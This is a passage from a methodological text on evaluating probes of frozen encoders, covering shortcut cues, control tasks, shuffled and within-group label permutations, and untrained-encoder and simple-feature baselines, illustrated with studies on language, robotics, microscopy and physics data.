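Those networks were trained end to end, but in one task Xu and colleagues froze the encoder of a code model and trained only its decoder, which is far larger than a typical head, to predict how long programs take to run. The cue was programming language. The average error was 165 milliseconds for combinations of language and running time with more than 100 training examples, and 530 milliseconds for those with fewer than 20. Part of that gap may be unrelated to the cue, since unusual running times may be harder to predict in any language. Giving rare combinations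 more weight in training lowered their error to 414 milliseconds but raised the error for common ones to 205.

For politeness, the researcher could group the test texts by rating and length and check whether the head overrates long texts within each rating. A more direct test is to add neutral sentences to a text, confirm with human raters that it is no more polite than before, and see whether the head's prediction rises.

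### Predicting the target from the cue alone

If a researcher suspects that the head relies on a particular cue, she can train a predictor on that cue alone. If the predictor scores as well as the head, the head's score is no evidence that the encoder represents anything beyond the cue. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes for harmful requests with a predictor that used only the words of the prompt. The probes were clearly better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set, much of this advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

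The comparison is especially important in work on benchmark contamination, which occurs when a language model's training data includes the questions later used to test it. Researchers can look for traces of this by training a head to separate suspect questions from reference questions the model has not seen. But the head will use any difference between the two sets, including topic or style.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) measured how large such differences can be. WikiMIA, a common test set for these methods, takes its seen and unseen texts from different periods. A classifier without access to the language model told them apart with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each set) of about 0.855. When both sets came from the same part of one corpus, the classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521, about chance.

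Braun therefore requires the sets to be exchangeable. Without contamination, someone who saw only the texts should do no better than chance at saying which set each came from. The surest way is to split a pool of questions at random and put one half in the training data, but most existing benchmarks have no suitable reference set. Braun also takes the model's vectors from before the answer appears, because a head trained on later vectors could detect how well the model handles a question, which is what contamination is supposed to explain.

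Subtracting the text-only classifier's accuracy from the head's does not reliably remove the effect of surface differences, because a weak text-only classifier can make any head look good. In Braun's simulations without contamination, the subtraction raised a false alarm 3 per cent of the time when the text-only classifier had 96 features and 99 per cent of the time when it had 1,200. The larger classifier was harder to fit with the same number of examples, so accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 and the head looked better by comparison.

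Braun instead tests how the head's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Let Aₗ be the accuracy at layer l and B the accuracy of the text-only classifier. If the weights wₗ sum to zero, then

Σ wₗ(Aₗ − B) = Σ wₗAₗ

and B drops out. Surface differences may themselves be easier to decode at some layers than at others, so Braun also subtracts a placebo. This is the same statistic for two groups of reference questions, all unseen, chosen to differ in their surface features.

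The most rigorous test used language models whose developers had deliberately added a random selection of benchmark questions to the training data, 7 or 50 times. The text-only classifier scored about 0.51, as it should. One of four comparisons gave a p-value of 0.0075, meaning that a result that large would be rare without contamination. But it came from the model trained on the questions 7 times, not 50. The placebo result also depended on how the reference questions were divided, and its standard deviation was at least 1.3 times that of the distribution Braun was testing against. Allowing for this raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun reached no verdict. The test may be too insensitive to detect a trace that exists, but the high scores on sets like WikiMIA are not evidence that heads can detect one.

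### Moving to a new corpus

A researcher who can't identify the cue can hold out a whole source of data. Grouping related examples, as in the peptide study, keeps near-copies of training examples out of the test set. Holding out a corpus also breaks correlations with its topics, authors and raters' habits.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) did this for language proficiency in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. They collected 6,049 texts by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages, each rated at one of five levels, and trained linear and nonlinear heads on seven frozen text encoders. They measured agreement with the ratings by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalizes large errors more than small ones.

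With a random split, agreement averaged 0.587 over all heads and layers, and the best heads exceeded 0.7. On corpora left out of training, the average fell to 0.379. A predictor based only on text length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446 on the random split and 0.336 on the left-out corpora, so the heads' average lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

Knowing which corpus a text comes from helps predict its level. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 are at the second or third level, while all but one of the 488 texts in one English corpus are at the third level or above. Based on the published counts, predicting the average level of each corpus would give an R² of about 0.17 without any other information about the text. Topics may also help, since exam questions often differ by level.

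Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the heads learned properties of the corpora rather than a general dimension of proficiency. That is plausible, but the fall in agreement could have other causes. Leaving out the Arabic corpus also leaves out all the Arabic, and an encoder might represent proficiency in Arabic along a different direction. The corpora also define the levels differently. In one, judges compared pairs of essays, and in another, the level came from the student's course. Kappa also tends to be lower when nearly all the texts are at two adjacent levels. The length-based predictor's score dropped too, which suggests that at least some of the fall has nothing to do with the encoders.

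Training a new head on part of the unfamiliar corpus can help explain why the old one failed. If the new head succeeds, the target can be predicted from the embeddings there, although the new head may also rely on a shortcut. In Jayabahu's experiments, heads that could read a bit stated in the prompt had an AUROC as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, but heads trained on the new task reached 1.000. If the new head also fails, the embeddings may lack the property, or the ratings may be too noisy to predict.

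The nine corpora would also allow narrower comparisons. Two are in Portuguese, so a head could be trained on one and tested on the other without changing the language. Three others, in Czech, German and Italian, belong to one project that drew its texts from standardised tests, so training on one of these and testing on another would change the language but keep the type of task much the same.

Success on a new corpus doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because some cues hold in almost every corpus. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) raises this problem for heads that predict grammatical relations. Researchers often give such a head the embedding of one word at a time, assuming it then can't work out the grammar from the rest of the sentence. But Kunz and Kuhlmann found that, from a single embedding in the text encoder BERT, a small head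 could identify the next word 62.3 per cent of the time and the previous word 51.2 per cent of the time, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. With embeddings taken before BERT mixes in any context, neither figure exceeded about 12 per cent.

Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose the context-only hypothesis, that a grammar head uses only the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that any study claiming to find grammatical structure in embeddings should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines and restrictions on the head are not enough to do so. With up to 1,024 training examples, embeddings without context did better than BERT's middle layer at naming grammatical relations. If BERT stored these relations in an easily readable form, its middle layer should have had the greatest advantage when examples were scarce. They suspect that heads start with simple clues, such as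 the word "the", which are clearer before BERT adds context.

Their experiments show that information about neighbouring words is available, but not that grammar heads depend on it. Testing that would require conflict examples, in which the neighbours are the same but the grammar differs. For instance, "raced" has the same words within three places on either side in "The horse raced past the barn" and "The horse raced past the barn fell", but it is the main verb only in the first. A head that used only those neighbours would have to give the same output for both.

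## Control tasks and shuffled labels

A researcher can test for a particular shortcut only if she already suspects it. Memorisation is easier to test for, because she can train the same head on random labels, which no encoder could have learned to represent, and measure how well it does.

### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang did this for part-of-speech tagging, in which a head receives the embedding of one word in a sentence and names the word's grammatical category. The embeddings came from ELMo, a text encoder with two contextual layers. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English with 45 tags. To build the control task:

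1. List every word type in the corpus. A type is a distinct word, such as "run", and each occurrence of it is a token.
2. For each type v, draw one of the 45 tags at random and call it C(v). Draw the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so that common tags stay common.
3. Give every token the label of its type. A sentence x₁, …, x_T then has the labels C(x₁), …, C(x_T), whatever its words mean in context.
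4. Train a new head of the same design on the same embeddings with these labels, and score it on held-out sentences.

In a control task, "run" might be labeled an adjective in every sentence. A head can predict that label correctly only by identifying the word from its embedding and memorizing the label assigned to it. It can't learn the label of a word that isn't in the training set, so the best possible accuracy is the share of test tokens whose word types appear in the training set, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest.

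Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edges, where the head has to find a word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. They randomly gave each word type one of three rules, which attach the word to itself, to the first word or to the last word. They used rules because the answer is a position and sentences differ in length, so a random position drawn for each word type might not exist in every sentence.

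### Selectivity depends on the head

The table gives percentages for part-of-speech heads on ELMo's first layer.

| Head | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

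Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear head raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The small gain on the real tags could easily come from the head's greater ability to memorise words, so it doesn't show that ELMo stores some grammatical information in a nonlinear form. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones, so nearly all of the other 990 units were unnecessary for tagging.

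Low selectivity shows that a head could have achieved much of its score by memorising, but not that it did. The first and third heads in the table have almost the same accuracy on real tags, and they may well use mostly the same information. Hewitt and Liang looked for differences by comparing the errors of ten heads of each kind. The larger heads were better at telling nouns from adjectives, but they often mislabelled company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." by tagging "Systems" as a plural proper noun. They may have done this by combining two separate cues themselves, that the word is part of a name and that it ends in -s, which a linear head is less able to do.

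They tried six ways of restricting the heads. Limiting the rank or the size of the hidden layer worked on both tasks. Weight decay worked too, especially for dependency edges, but only within a narrow range of strengths. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for tagging with little loss of accuracy, but it substantially lowered accuracy on dependency edges. Early stopping made little difference to tagging, though it helped heads with hidden layers on dependency edges. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, didn't reliably help heads with hidden layers.

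On dependency edges, the default bilinear head, which compares two words' embeddings through a single matrix, scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. Dropout did help here, raising selectivity to 16.7. (The paper's text gives 16.7 for the default head, but its results table lists that figure under dropout.) The default head with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Weight decay raised this to 6.2 and lowered accuracy on the real task to 90.5. Even after such tuning, the most accurate head had two hidden layers and scored 92.8, against 91.0 for the bilinear head. A bilinear head may therefore be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, and a researcher who insisted on the most selective head would miss it.

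A capacity sweep shows this trade-off. The researcher trains heads of increasing width on both the real and the control labels and plots the two scores against width. If the real score levels off at ten units while the control score keeps climbing, the extra width mostly helps the head memorise. If the real score climbs as well, the larger head may be extracting information from the embeddings that the smaller one can't, or it may be learning the target itself, and the researcher can't tell which from the sweep alone.

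### A reversal between two layers

Control tasks can also change which embedding looks better. Several earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for tagging. Hewitt and Liang also found higher accuracy with the first layer, but higher selectivity with the second.

| Head | Layer | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 31.4 |
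| One hidden layer | First | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | Second | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The first layer is closer to the input, so words are easier to identify from its embeddings. Knowing the word helps a lot with tagging, since many words nearly always have the same tag. The first layer's lead of 0.6 points could therefore come from word identity and not from a better representation of grammar.

That doesn't make the second layer better at representing grammar. Any layer that makes words harder to identify without losing much tagging accuracy will gain selectivity, even if it encodes the tags no more clearly. The reversal is also less general than the paper suggests. On dependency edges, the bilinear head had higher accuracy and slightly higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2) on the first layer. Only the hidden-layer head was more selective on the second.

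### Three ways to randomise labels

Papers often cite Hewitt and Liang for any control with random labels, but the result depends on how the researcher randomises them.

| Control | What the random labels preserve | What a high control score reveals | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permute labels across all examples | The overall distribution of labels | Leaked test labels, or a metric that is easy to satisfy | Shortcuts, near-copies and memorised types |
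| Fix one random label per type | A consistent label for each type | The head can recognise types and memorise their labels | Rules and shortcuts that hold across types |
| Permute labels within each group | The distribution of labels in each group | Group membership alone predicts the target | Shortcuts unrelated to the group |

In the plain shuffled-label control, the researcher permutes labels across examples. This breaks every link between embeddings and labels, so a head trained on the permuted labels should do no better than chance on new examples. If it does better, the test labels have leaked into the procedure. Suppose the researcher picks the ten embedding dimensions that correlate best with politeness ratings across all 500 texts, and only then splits the texts into training and test sets. If she permutes all 500 ratings before picking the dimensions, her head will still have a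 held-out R² of roughly 0.1, assuming 768 uncorrelated dimensions. The control reveals the mistake only if she uses the permuted labels to repeat every step that used the original ones, including the choice of layer.

A plain shuffle doesn't detect near-copies that appear on both sides of the split, because it gives each copy its own random rating. To detect them, she would give all copies of a text, or all texts by one author, the same random rating. This is the second control in the table, with the author as the type.

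### Chance levels and easy metrics

A plain shuffle also measures what a head scores when there is nothing to find, which is often not the value one would assume. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) trained linear heads on all 49 sets of internal vectors from Gemma-4-12B, a language model that takes in raw sound, and ran a shuffled control at every layer. Real heads reached an R² of 0.93 for voice pitch and 0.94 for loudness, while the controls stayed near −0.06.

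That is about what overfitting should produce. If each fold trained on about 64,000 frames of sound, the formula for pure noise gives −0.064 for 3,840 dimensions. At the embedding layer, the real pitch head scored −0.02, which is slightly above the control, though it would look like failure if compared with zero. In some deep layers the controls swung to much lower values, so Rahul and colleagues gave little weight to isolated regression results there.

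The controls, including shuffled labels, couldn't show whether the heads used the intended property. For example, a new word usually begins with a change of speech sound, so a head could seem to detect word onsets by detecting any such change. Rahul and colleagues therefore trained another head to tell word onsets from sound changes in the middle of words.

Shuffling is good at exposing a metric that is too generous. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained heads with a 1,024-unit hidden layer to read the answers to simple word tasks from six language models. Nadaf counted a prediction as correct if the answer was among the head's ten best guesses. On the task of naming an object's colour, the heads scored between 0.82 and 0.88. Control heads, trained with the answers shuffled among the objects, scored between 0.88 and 0.99.

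The test objects never appeared in training, so the control heads can't have succeeded by memorising them. Ten guesses are enough to cover most common colours. Nadaf required a head to beat its control by at least 0.05, which prevented six false positives, one per model. But allowing ten guesses also makes a true positive hard to find. With controls at 0.88 or above, even a perfect head could lead by at most 0.12. Nadaf lists five combinations of task and model in which no decoder could recover the answer, and three of them are object-colour cases. For those three, the test was inconclusive, and scoring only the head's first guess would have been more informative.

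*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) combines shuffled labels with heads of different widths. The researchers used the internal vectors of π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, to predict how much of a task remained. They trained each head, from a linear one to one with 1,024 hidden units, once on true labels and once on shuffled ones. The gap in performance between the two stayed large even for the widest heads, which they take as a sign that progress is a meaningful property of the layer.

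This sweep is weaker evidence than one with a label per type. On new trajectories, shuffled labels are unpredictable at any width, so a gap appears whenever progress is predictable at all. Finding the width at which the heads can memorise would require checking their error on the shuffled training labels.

The gap also doesn't show what the head relies on. A linear head at the same layer had an R² of 0.95, but its output hardly changed when the researchers changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple there. It was apparently tracking the robot's visible motion regardless of the task. A head at a later layer, trained to respond to the instruction, had an R² of only 0.33 on the original data, although the labels for the changed instructions were rough approximations.

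### Shuffling within a group

Permuting labels within groups tests whether a head relies on a specific shortcut. The earlier head, which uses only text length, has an R² of 0.64. After a plain shuffle, R² falls to about zero or below, which makes the original score look excellent. If the researcher instead permutes the ratings only within narrow bands of text length, long texts still have high ratings, so a head trained on the permuted ratings again scores about 0.64. The difference between the real and control scores is then close to zero, which correctly shows that the head uses only length.

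If the bands are wide, the permutation weakens the link between length and rating, and the control underestimates the shortcut. If they are very narrow, many texts keep their own ratings, since a random permutation within a band of k texts leaves each rating in place with probability 1/k. With 500 texts, 20 bands of 25 would be a reasonable compromise.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used this method to rule out position as a shortcut. They had two language models reason through a question in writing and saved the internal vector at each token of the reasoning. They then inserted each vector into a second run of the model, which had to answer the same question immediately. A vector was labeled "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. Linear heads learned to predict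 this label from the vector, with separate heads for each of 25 tasks.

Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a head could score well by estimating a vector's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran two controls. The first gave every position one fixed random label, like a control task with positions in place of words. The second permuted the real labels among all vectors at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but randomized which questions succeeded. The table gives average AUROC at the main layer of each model.

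| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels permuted within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The first control shows that the heads can recognise positions well enough to learn arbitrary labels for them, at least partly. The second shows that position helps very little in predicting the real labels, since its AUROC is close to 0.5, which is chance. The real heads scored higher than this second control on every task in both models, though on a task about judging causes, Qwen's real AUROC was 0.524, only 0.042 above the control.

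Permuting labels within positions does not test for another shortcut. A head could score well by recognising questions the model finds easy, since these may have many recovering vectors. The researchers kept each question's vectors together when splitting the data, which stops a head from memorising questions but not from judging their difficulty. Permuting the labels within each question would test for this, because every question would keep its success rate. The same idea could be applied to elapsed time in the robot study, where progress is defined as the share of time remaining. Permuting those labels among frames recorded at the same time step would show how well a head can do by estimating the time alone.

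### Random targets for regression

A control task becomes a regression problem when each type gets a random real number instead of a random tag, and R² replaces accuracy. The numbers should come from the distribution of the real target so that both tasks have the same spread. If a share s of the test examples belong to types seen in training, a head that memorises those types' numbers perfectly and predicts the mean for the rest has an expected R² of about s.

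Each text in the politeness study occurs only once, so giving each text a random number would be the same as a plain shuffle. The researcher needs a type that recurs, such as the author. She could give each author a random rating, assign it to all of that author's texts, and train the head again. If this control head reaches 0.40 and the real head 0.62, recognising authors might explain a large part of the real score.

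The control works differently when the test set contains only new types. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured selectivity throughout the training of two language models. Five of their twelve targets were numbers, such as the log-probability of a word or of a word given the one before it. They put 80 per cent of the words or word sequences in the training set and the rest in the test set, and gave each word or sequence a random value for the control. The control R² was negative at every stage of training, so selectivity was higher than the real R².

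For a new type, the random value is independent of anything the head has learned. If the values have variance σ² and the head's predictions have variance v around the same mean, the average squared error is σ² + v. The control score is therefore

R² = 1 − (σ² + v)/σ² = −v/σ²

A head whose predictions vary at all gets a negative control R², and subtracting it raises selectivity. If v is 30 per cent of σ², a real R² of 0.60 becomes a selectivity of 0.90. This increase grows as the head overfits more. For a least-squares head with 100 dimensions and 200 examples, the expected control R² is about −1.03, so a head with a real R² of zero would have a selectivity of 1.03.

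This did little harm in the study. Wang and colleagues wanted to know when in training a property becomes easier to decode, and the control scores changed so little over time that subtracting them mostly shifted the curve upwards. Using the raw scores instead changed their finding about the order of events for only one of the twelve targets in each model. It would matter much more in a comparison of two encoders or two heads, because the subtraction would favour the one with the worse control score. The simplest remedy is to report both scores and treat a negative control score as zero when subtracting. Because the test set contains only new types, memorised labels can't have raised the real score anyway.

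Selectivity can also mislead in the other direction. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at every stage for two of the other targets, which describe a word's place in the sentence's grammatical tree. Training and test sentences shared many words here, and a linear head could read a word's identity more easily than its place in the tree. The real scores still rose as the language models trained. Negative selectivity therefore shows only that the random labels were easier to predict, not that the property is missing.

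### Does memorising make a fair comparison?

A control task of this kind differs from real language because a head can solve it with a lookup table of one label per word, ignoring context. Real grammar is ambiguous. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that "love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". A control task would give it the same label in both. Critics can fairly ask why a head's skill at such an artificial task should indicate how it does a natural one. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the head learned it" as a false dichotomy, but their reasons concern information, not the design of the control.

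The control task rewards memorising by design, because it measures how well the head could do by memorising alone. This is useful in part-of-speech tagging, where word identity is a strong cue. It is less relevant to a property that depends mainly on context, as the negative scores for grammatical position show.

High selectivity is evidence against memorising, but it doesn't show whether the rule came from the encoder or from the labels. A head may learn the rule from the ratings and use the embedding only as a readable copy of the text. It then does well on the real task but, unless it can also memorise, badly on the control task, which has no rule to learn. Its selectivity will be high even though the encoder contributed nothing beyond that copy.

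### When the encoder helps with random labels

Hewitt and Liang say that only the head can learn a control task, since the random labels can't be in the encoder. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that complicates this. Instead of training a separate head, they put 200 trainable vectors in front of the text and had the frozen language model GPT-2 produce the part-of-speech tag. They compared this prompting probe with a linear head and a head with hidden layers, and repeated everything on GPT-2 with random weights.

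| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prompting probe is the least selective of the three when measured by the control task, but results on the random network suggest the opposite. There, the prompting probe barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58, while the other two probes learn a good deal. Li and colleagues conclude that control-task accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. All three probes had much lower control-task accuracy on the random network than on the pretrained one, so the pretrained weights must have helped them learn the random labels.

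They can help because a head needs both the word's identity and its label to solve a control task, and only the label is new. A pretrained encoder may well make the word easier to identify, and the prompting probe can use all of GPT-2's layers to connect the word with its label.

The control-task score of 74.48 is still the right number for judging whether memorising could explain the prompting probe's result on this encoder, but it depends on the encoder as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang relied on the same dependence when they compared ELMo's two layers, since the same head memorised better from one than from the other. The prompting probe's failure on the random network isn't clear proof of selectivity. Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random network may prevent the trainable vectors from steering it at all, in which case the probe failed because it couldn't work there,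 rather than because it tends not to learn tasks by itself.

Pretraining doesn't always make memorising easier. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's contextual layers with untrained ones, a linear head's accuracy on the control task rose from 71.2 to 75.7. Their network still had ELMo's pretrained word vectors, while the random GPT-2 had no pretrained parts, which may explain why the two results are opposite.

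## Untrained encoders, random vectors and simple features as baselines

A control task changes only the labels, but researchers can also keep the real labels and replace the embeddings with inputs that depend less on pretraining. If a head trained on those inputs does as well, the score on the original embeddings isn't evidence that pretraining helped.

### Six baselines

The first baseline in this table ignores the input, and the last differs from the pretrained encoder only in its training data.

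| Baseline | What it keeps of the input | What the pretrained encoder's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the mean | Nothing | Whether the head predicts anything at all |
| A random vector for each example | Nothing, but the head has just as many numbers to fit | Predictive information of any kind, after allowing for overfitting |
| Simple surface features | A few known quantities, such as text length or average brightness | Predictive information beyond those quantities |
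| The encoder's input layer | Single words or image patches, without context | What the later layers add by combining them |
| An untrained encoder | Whatever the architecture lets through with random weights | What training added to the architecture |
| An encoder trained on scrambled data | Much the same, plus any general effect of training | What the encoder learned from the structure that scrambling destroys |

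Heads sometimes do worse than always predicting the mean, so that baseline is worth reporting. *Bombadil* (Kirk, Bednarski and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a network on electrical recordings from plants, then trained a head on it to estimate seven measures of plant stress. The head's estimates correlated with the real measurements on all seven, with averages between 0.27 and 0.71, but on three of them its errors were larger than if it had always predicted the species' mean. About half of its squared error was a constant offset for each sensor, which a correlation doesn't measure.

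Ro and colleagues, who predict properties of language models from embeddings of the models' outputs, build the random-vector baseline into their score. They call it "skill over floor":

skill = s(encoder's embeddings) − s(random vectors of the same width)

Here s is the task's metric, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The random vectors are Gaussian. With only 260 language models and embeddings of up to 768 dimensions, a head can easily fit patterns by luck. The subtraction is also meant to make encoders of different widths comparable.

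Whether it does so depends on the metric. On held-out data, random vectors give a rank correlation of about zero at any width, so there is little to subtract. Their R² falls as the width grows, from about −0.06 with 10 dimensions to −1.03 with 100 in the earlier least-squares example. If a 10-dimensional and a 100-dimensional encoder both had an R² of 0.30, subtracting these baselines would give them skills of 0.36 and 1.33. The wider encoder would score higher only because its baseline is lower. Reporting both the encoder's R² and the baseline avoids this problem, as reporting both terms does for selectivity.

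Ro and colleagues also gave an encoder the answers of a different language model, so that the vectors looked realistic but belonged to the wrong example. Skill fell from 0.46 to about zero. A much simpler baseline, a single leaderboard score for each language model, predicted human preferences with a skill of 0.71, against 0.69 for the best encoders.

A text encoder's input layer holds one context-free vector per word. These vectors are also learned in pretraining, so this baseline tests the later layers, not pretraining as a whole. Training on scrambled data takes the most compute of the six baselines because it requires a second pretraining run. For example, shuffling the words within each text lets the encoder learn which words occur together but not how their order matters.

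### Why untrained encoders score well

In an early study, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained heads to predict grammatical labels from frozen recurrent networks and found that networks with random weights did surprisingly well. Pretrained networks had a larger lead when the heads had fewer labelled examples. According to *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023), the finding that random encoders can nearly match pretrained ones became a strong criticism of probing.

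Random weights, like a random projection, tend to keep similar inputs close together, which can be enough for a head with plenty of labels. How much of the input they preserve depends on the architecture. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of network, a ResNet and a PointNet, on nuclear physics data. The detectors record each event as a cloud of points, each with a position and an electric charge. The ResNet combines neighbouring points in many layers. The PointNet transforms each point separately, then keeps the largest value of each feature over all the points. Both produce 512 numbers per event. The table gives the accuracy of a linear head on two tasks, with the encoder either trained on a simpler task or left untrained.

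| Embedding | Magnesium-20 decays, three classes | Boron-10 reactions, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common class) | 0.543 | 0.517 |
| Untrained ResNet | 0.911 | 0.521 |
| Untrained PointNet | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| Trained ResNet | 0.978 | 0.627 |
| Trained PointNet | 1.000 | 0.899 |

The untrained PointNet, with about 84,000 parameters, beat the trained ResNet, with about 21 million, on all four of the study's tasks. This is probably partly because physicists assigned the magnesium labels from a particle's track length and energy. The largest value of a random feature over all the points roughly measures how far the track extends in some direction, or how much charge it has, so a linear head can recover both quantities from an untrained encoder.

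Wheeler and colleagues conclude that the architecture supplies a large part of the useful structure. In all 16 of their comparisons with a linear head, macro-F1 rose more between guessing the most common class and using an untrained encoder than between using an untrained encoder and a trained one. Macro-F1 averages a score over the classes and heavily penalizes always giving the same answer. On the boron task, the untrained ResNet appears to gain 0.17 in macro-F1 over guessing the most common class, but its accuracy is no better than chance. Measured by accuracy, training contributed more than the architecture in 2 of the 16 comparisons, both of them the ResNet on boron.

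Random directions can also do well when the vectors they act on are already informative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Versions with some parts held at or near their random starting values scored 0.69 on a probing test, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. Because the language model was pretrained in both cases, the small gap is weak evidence about the model, but it shows that the learned directions added little on this test.

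### Microscope images

Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, tested several baselines on popular benchmarks for microscopy encoders. The simplest describes an image only by the mean brightness of each colour channel, and another adds the standard deviation and skewness. Neither contains information about shape. They also tested untrained encoders, including ResNets, vision transformers and a single layer of random filters. For tissue images, they drew lines between neighbouring cell nuclei and gave an encoder only this drawing, which removes all colour, texture and cell shape.

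Their tests on cell cultures don't train a head. In RxRx3-core, each image shows cells in which scientists have disrupted one gene. The benchmark combines the embeddings for each of 736 genes into a profile and ranks all pairs of genes by the cosine similarity of their profiles. The score is the share of gene pairs with a known functional relationship that rank in the top 5 per cent, so a random ranking would score about 5 per cent.

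Untrained vision transformers scored about as well as pretrained ones and OpenPhenom, an encoder pretrained on cell images. The single layer of random filters was competitive with the best of these, and the brightness statistics recovered a substantial part of the signal. Pretrained and untrained transformers also ranked the gene pairs in a similar order, which suggests that they relied on much the same information. Untrained encoders also matched pretrained ones on another benchmark that groups drugs by how they act. Neither test used a trained head, so the untrained encoders' scores came from the similarities that random weights preserve.

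Svatko and colleagues got a very different result when they classified ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours in each embedding, again without a head. The untrained networks failed to capture the categories, while the accuracy of pretrained networks rose from layer to layer. On the gene benchmark, scores stayed flat or fell in the deeper layers, where one would expect an encoder to form more abstract features.

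ResNets did poorly on the gene benchmark with or without pretraining. Most of the variance in their embeddings lay in two directions, and cosine similarity depends mainly on the directions with the most variance. A trained head could have given more weight to the other directions, so a test without a head can underestimate what an embedding contains.

Pretraining did help on some cell-culture tests. In JUMP-CP, where the task is to match images of cells treated with the same compound, pretrained encoders did better overall, but the result varied among the eight compounds. Only pretrained encoders reliably detected some compounds, untrained encoders detected others almost as well as pretrained ones, and no encoder reliably detected the rest. Two large encoders pretrained on private collections of similar images also reached about 1.5 times the recall of all the other encoders on a balanced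 version of the gene benchmark. One member of the research team works for the company that developed these two encoders. Pretraining can therefore improve scores on this benchmark, even though the public encoders gained little from theirs.

The tissue benchmark HEST-1k involves training a regression model to predict the activity of 50 genes at each place in a tissue sample from an image of that place. The score is the average correlation between predicted and measured activity in patients held out of training. The table shows results for four cancers, using a version of the data that averages over larger regions. Except for the cell count, each figure is for the best model of its kind.

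| Input and encoder | Kidney | Prostate | Skin | Colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, untrained encoder | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Number of cells | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Positions of cells | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Image, encoder pretrained on other kinds of image | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Image, encoder pretrained on tissue | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The tissue encoders score almost the same on kidney and colon cancer, but their lead over an untrained encoder is 0.25 on kidney and only 0.11 on colon. Pretraining therefore mattered much more for kidney than for colon, which the encoders' scores alone would not show.

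How good an encoder looks also depends on the baseline. On prostate cancer, the tissue encoder's score of 0.49 is impressive compared with an untrained encoder's, but less so compared with the 0.37 from simply counting cells. The count also does nearly as well as the full map of cell positions, and Svatko and colleagues accept that it may explain much of what the map predicts. Many of these scores varied by 0.05 or more between groups of patients, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

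### The gap depends on the number of labels

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) show in *What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* how much the size of the training set can change a comparison with an untrained encoder. They described the same human movements in two formats, such as a full description of the body and one with only the joint rotations. An encoder with a separate input layer for each format turned both into vectors. It received no information about which descriptions belonged to the same movement.

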